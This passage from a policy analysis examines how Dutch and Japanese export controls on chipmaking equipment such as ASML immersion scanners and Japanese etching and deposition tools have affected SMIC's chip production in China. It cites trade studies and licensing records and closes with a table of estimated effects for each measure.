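SMIC had prepared for the Dutch rule by the time it applied. American Affairs reports that SMIC asked ASML in mid-2023 to speed up deliveries of the NXT:2050i, and ASML could keep shipping listed models until the end of the year. Hayakawa and colleagues estimate that in the rule's first four months, Chinese imports in the customs category that covers most Dutch scanners were six to ten times what the comparison implied.

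Orders for the newest models then stopped, and Chinese buyers bought the NXT:1980i instead. According to ASML's specifications, the direct loss was about 0.2 nm of overlay accuracy per machine. That may have lowered SMIC's yield somewhat, but it didn't reduce the number of wafers SMIC could process, since at the end of 2024 it had more scanners than it could use.

The Dutch rule of September 2024 on the older models mainly made diversion harder, since sales to SMIC's advanced lines already needed an American licence. Before the rule, a factory that makes older chips could order an NXT:1980i without Dutch permission and then pass it to an advanced line. The rule's effect depends on how many applications the Dutch government refuses, a number the government doesn't publish.

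*The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that China's several hundred DUV machines will almost certainly be able to print millions of high-end logic dies in 2026. Not all of those dies would work, and each new Ascend chip needs two, but the estimate fits the evidence that immersion scanners have not been SMIC's main constraint.

### Did Japan stop its companies from replacing American ones?

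Japan's list mostly covers tools that American companies also make, so in practice its main purpose was to stop Japanese firms from taking over the American companies' sales. CSIS argues that this is why allied participation mattered. Japanese firms could have gained a lot of business. In 2021 the memory maker YMTC bought 46 per cent of its etching equipment from Lam Research and 11 per cent from Applied Materials, according to investment bank figures that Fuller cites. Tokyo Electron supplied 18 per cent, and three Chinese-owned companies together supplied about 21 per cent. When YMTC lost its American suppliers, Tokyo Electron was the obvious replacement.

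Chinese customs data divide the tools more finely than Japanese data do. Hayakawa and colleagues ran three versions of their analysis on them, with different allowances for seasons and existing trends:

| Tool and exporter | Chinese imports after the exporter's rule took effect, relative to the comparison | Clear result in all three versions? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical vapour deposition, Japan | 65–70% lower | Yes |
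| Heat treatment, Japan | from 54% lower to 14% higher | No |
| Chemical vapour deposition, Japan | from 1% lower to 69% higher | No |
| Dry etching, Japan | 10–51% lower | No |
| Step-and-repeat aligners, Japan | 5–8 times as high | Yes |
| Other projection lithography, Japan | from 18% lower to 20% higher | No |
| Other projection lithography, Netherlands | 6–10 times as high | Yes |

The fall in imports of equipment for physical vapour deposition, which coats wafers with material knocked or evaporated from a solid source, is the best evidence that Japan's list reduced sales. But in two of the three versions, imports had already dropped between the announcement and the start of licensing, so something else probably contributed too. For etching, the main version is compatible with anything from a fall of two thirds to a rise of 60 per cent. The aligners were probably simple lithography machines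 for making older chips, and Japan doesn't control those machines.

The evidence of buying ahead is clearer for Japanese projection scanners. China's imports of them more than doubled between the announcement of the controls and the start of licensing, then returned to roughly the expected level.

Japan's controls have prevented some replacement of American tools, but nobody has shown how much. A good deal of trade continued, as Tokyo Electron's growing sales to companies on American lists show. SMIC was short of American etching and deposition tools in late 2024, which suggests that Japanese tools could not replace all of them, either because Japan refused the licences or because the tools didn't suit SMIC's process.

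Alignment with Japan also weakened the American rules in one respect. Fuller reports that Washington changed its description of some controlled tools from "capable of" advanced work to "designed for" it, to match Japan's wording. The change makes it easier for a supplier to argue that a versatile machine isn't covered.

None of the three big American toolmakers competes with Tokyo Electron in machines that coat wafers with resist and develop it, so Japan could restrict these machines without any American rule. But Japan's controls cover only the EUV version, so they have had practically no effect on factories without EUV.

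### Did loose American licensing make SMIC's 7 nm chip possible?

Fuller argued in November 2023 that SMIC's ability to make the processor for Huawei's Mate 60 Pro was "a direct result of loose licensing" in Washington. A source close to American toolmakers told him that the Commerce Department was approving licences with little regard for its own technical standards. SMIC also used the names of its older factories to order machines that only its advanced Shanghai plant could plausibly use, and intermediaries bought spare parts for SMIC. If he is right, some of the apparent gap in the allied controls was a gap in the American controls.

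He had been more confident a few months earlier, when he argued in his brief for DIIS that the controls had become especially effective because SMIC could no longer obtain 11 types of American tool that had no substitute.

Licensing records that the House Select Committee later obtained support part of his argument. One toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its affiliates between January 2021 and December 2024. The department approved 110 and refused 22, and the rest were pending or returned. Another toolmaker applied for 66, and the department approved 39 and refused five. The committee thinks these licences were very likely not for advanced tools, but many ordinary etchers and deposition machines can also be used to make 7 nm chips.

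The timing fits less well. The Mate 60 Pro went on sale in August 2023 and wafers take about three months to make, so the machines that made the first phones' chips must have been running by the spring. The jump in American equipment sales that Fuller cites came in the third quarter, too late to explain those chips, and SMIC already had most of the equipment it needed by then.

Later events support Fuller's broader claim that enforcement matters. SMIC ran short of American tools as American toolmakers sold less to listed companies. Fuller expected strict licensing and a lack of servicing to eventually push SMIC back to 14 nm, but it reached N+3 instead. That result is closer to his middle scenario, in which some licences and grey-market supplies let SMIC maintain and slowly expand its 7 nm production.

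### Could the allies loosen their controls?

The Netherlands and Japan could change their own laws, but the United States could undo much of the effect with its foreign direct product rule. Both are among the 33 countries exempt from the rule's December 2024 extension, and the United States could withdraw an exemption.

The United States has a second means of control through the American parts in the machines. In October 2023 it lowered the threshold at which its controls apply to certain lithography machines from 25 per cent American content to anything above zero, which Fuller describes as a veto. If the Dutch government repealed its 2024 rule, Washington could again require a licence for each NXT:1980i bound for an advanced Chinese factory. Factories making older chips could buy the machine freely, so the repeal would mostly remove the protection against diversion.

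Some of ASML's support for Chinese customers already requires American licences. In 2023 and 2024 the company applied for licences to send items to SwaySure and SiEn, two chipmakers linked to Huawei, and to its own repair subsidiaries in China. The Commerce Department had approved none of the applications that the House Select Committee saw. But most of ASML's exports leave from the Netherlands and do not need an American licence.

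The foreign direct product rule has changed allies' trade before, but unevenly. Hayakawa found that South Korea's memory chip exports to China fell after the United States tightened the rule in 2020, while Taiwan's exports of its main type of chip did not. *The Impact of the U.S.-China Conflict and the Strengthening of Export Controls* (Hayakawa, Ito and colleagues, 2022) found that Japan's own controls had no significant effect on exports between 2017 and 2021.

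### Could either one tighten them alone?

The Netherlands could restrict China's chip production by refusing every licence for immersion scanners. China's only other supplier would be Nikon, whose immersion machines need a Japanese licence. The refusals would slow expansion first, because China could keep using the scanners it has. Refusing parts and software for those scanners would also affect existing production.

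For Japan, the result would depend on the tool and the factory. American companies already need licences to supply advanced Chinese plants, so if Japan refused to sell those plants ordinary etchers, they would lose one of their last legal sources. A plant making older chips might buy from the American company Lam Research instead. Japan has the most leverage over coating and developing machines, though Fuller notes that these are much easier to develop than scanners, so Chinese suppliers might catch up sooner.

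Japan acted alone in 2019 when it tightened licensing for three chipmaking chemicals sold to South Korea. Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The impact of export controls on international trade*, found that South Korea shifted its purchases to Belgium, the United States and Taiwan, and that Korean firms' domestic production rose.

Both governments also face legal limits. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) compares powers over listed goods, end users, end uses and services, and identifies gaps between the American system and those of its allies. Both countries already control exports by listing equipment, so adding to those lists would be a smaller step than banning all help to a named company.

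### The effect of each measure

The effect sizes below are judgements based on evidence about trade, capacity and yield, because no study measures them directly. The two American measures are included for comparison.

| Measure | Direction of effect | Rough size so far | Confidence | What would change the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch refusal of EUV, since 2019 | Lowers density and probably yield from N+3 onwards | Little effect on Ascends up to 2025; since then perhaps 20% less logic per wafer than a 5 nm-class process | High on direction, low on size | SMIC matching 5 nm density at good yields without EUV |
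| Dutch rule on newer immersion scanners, 2023 | Pushed buyers to older models | Orders for two models fell to zero; almost no loss of wafers by the end of 2024 | Fairly high | Clearly better yields on SMIC lines that use the newer scanners |
| Dutch rule on older immersion scanners, 2024 | Limits future expansion and diversion | Near zero so far at SMIC | Medium | Dutch figures showing many refusals, or SMIC running short of scanners |
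| Dutch rule on measurement, deposition and upgrades, 2025 | Reinforces American controls | Unknown, probably small | Low | Yields on the same die before and after April 2025 |
| Japan's list, 2023 and later | Stops some replacement of American tools | Lower sales of some deposition tools; no measured loss of chips | Low | Licence data by product, or proof that unlisted Japanese tools filled SMIC's gaps |
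| Japan's control on coating and developing machines | None without EUV | Practically zero | High | Japan extending the control to machines for immersion lithography |
| American controls on tools | Lower yield and slow expansion | Probably larger than the effect of the allied immersion rules and Japan's list up to 2025 | Medium | SMIC's yields staying low after it obtains enough inspection tools |
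| American restrictions on HBM | Reduce the number of Ascends with HBM | The main limit on Ascend output in 2025 | Fairly high | Evidence that Huawei had unused memory in 2025 |
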